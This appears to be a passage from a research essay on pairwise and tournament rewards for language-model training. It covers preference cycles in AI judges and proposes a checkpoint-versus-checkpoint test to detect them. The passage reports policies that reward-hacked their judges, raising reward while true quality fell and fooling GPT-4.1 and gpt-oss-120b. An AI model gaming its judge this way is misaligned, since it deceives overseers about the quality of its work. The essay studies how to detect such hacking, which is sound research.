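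Relative rewards also did well in text generation. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies to write long research reports. When the reward was one overall score per report, the policy's benchmark score rose from 32.1 to 38.6 after 600 steps but was back at 32.1 after 1,100. A policy rewarded by pairwise win rates reached 50.6, and the best policy rewarded through knockout tournaments reached 55.1.

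These comparisons have weaknesses. A pointwise method that handled each criterion separately scored 50.7, about the same as pairwise win rates. The tournament results also varied widely between settings. One tournament format scored 46.0 with three tournaments per group and 55.1 with eight. Qwen2.5-72B judged the reports both in training and in the benchmark, so part of the gain could come from exploiting its errors.

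A knockout tournament doesn't solve the problem of cycles either, because the winner depends on the draw. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. If A meets B in the first round, C wins the tournament. If A meets C, B wins, and if A meets D, A wins. Yang and colleagues repeat the tournament with a new draw each time, which averages out the effect of the draw but leaves the three responses tied.

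Win rates within a group can reduce the influence of noise and extreme scores, but they do not help when the judge ranks a deceptive answer above honest ones. The pairwise judges that Yixin Liu and colleagues trained also supplied such win rates, and policies hacked the judges severely. The policy trained on the non-reasoning judge gained reward while its gold-standard score fell, and the one trained on the reasoning judge fooled GPT-4.1 almost every time.

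### Playing checkpoints against one another

Researchers could check whether a policy is exploiting a cycle by saving checkpoints throughout a training run and having the judge compare them with one another. They cannot tell from the training reward, because if every comparison has one winner, the average win rate within a group is always one half, however good or bad the responses are. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about tournament rewards and measure progress with an outside benchmark.

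A cycle and a universal winner would produce different win rates for later checkpoints against earlier ones, as the table shows with two simple examples. The rotation is the earlier self-play example, in which 60% of the policy's answers are A at the first checkpoint, C at the second, B at the third, and A again at the fourth. In the other example, a trick that beats everything else 90% of the time rises from 0% to 100% of the policy's output in three equal steps.

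| Later checkpoint against | Rotation | Spreading universal winner |
|---|---|---|
| The one before it | 53% | 63% |
| The one two before it | 47% | 77% |
| The one three before it | 50% | 90% |

In the rotation, each checkpoint beats the previous one but loses to the one before that. With a universal winner, later checkpoints beat earlier ones by a margin that grows with the distance between them.

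The effect of a cycle could be small enough to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 52.7% (rounded to 53% in the table), researchers would need about 2,750 independent comparisons for each pair of checkpoints. If the cycle affected only 5% of prompts, they would need 400 times as many, or about 1.1 million. It would take far less work to first identify the prompts on which the judge is cyclic and run the test on those. Looking at individual prompts would also keep researchers from mistaking a cycle created by averaging over different prompts for one in the judge's own preferences.

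The test also needs a quality measure that doesn't depend on an AI judge, such as accuracy on maths problems, hidden software tests or human ratings. If the checkpoints rotate while this measure stays flat or falls, the policy is being rewarded for changes that do not improve it. Another language model would be a poor substitute, since the hacked policies fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

Rotation would not prove that the judge's cycles caused it, because a policy might also lose to an earlier checkpoint after forgetting something useful. Researchers could check whether the same types of response disappear and then return. They could also repeat the run with each response rewarded by its average win rate against a fixed set of reference answers, which removes the cycles. If the rotation continued, it would have another cause.

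None of the experiments described above made these comparisons. Wang, like Lyu and colleagues, used judges that assess one answer at a time, so the judges' preferences could not have caused a rotation. Yixin Liu and colleagues trained policies on pairwise verdicts, but they measured progress only against a fixed baseline, GPT-4o, and this could hide a rotation. Their pairwise runs would be a good place to try the test.
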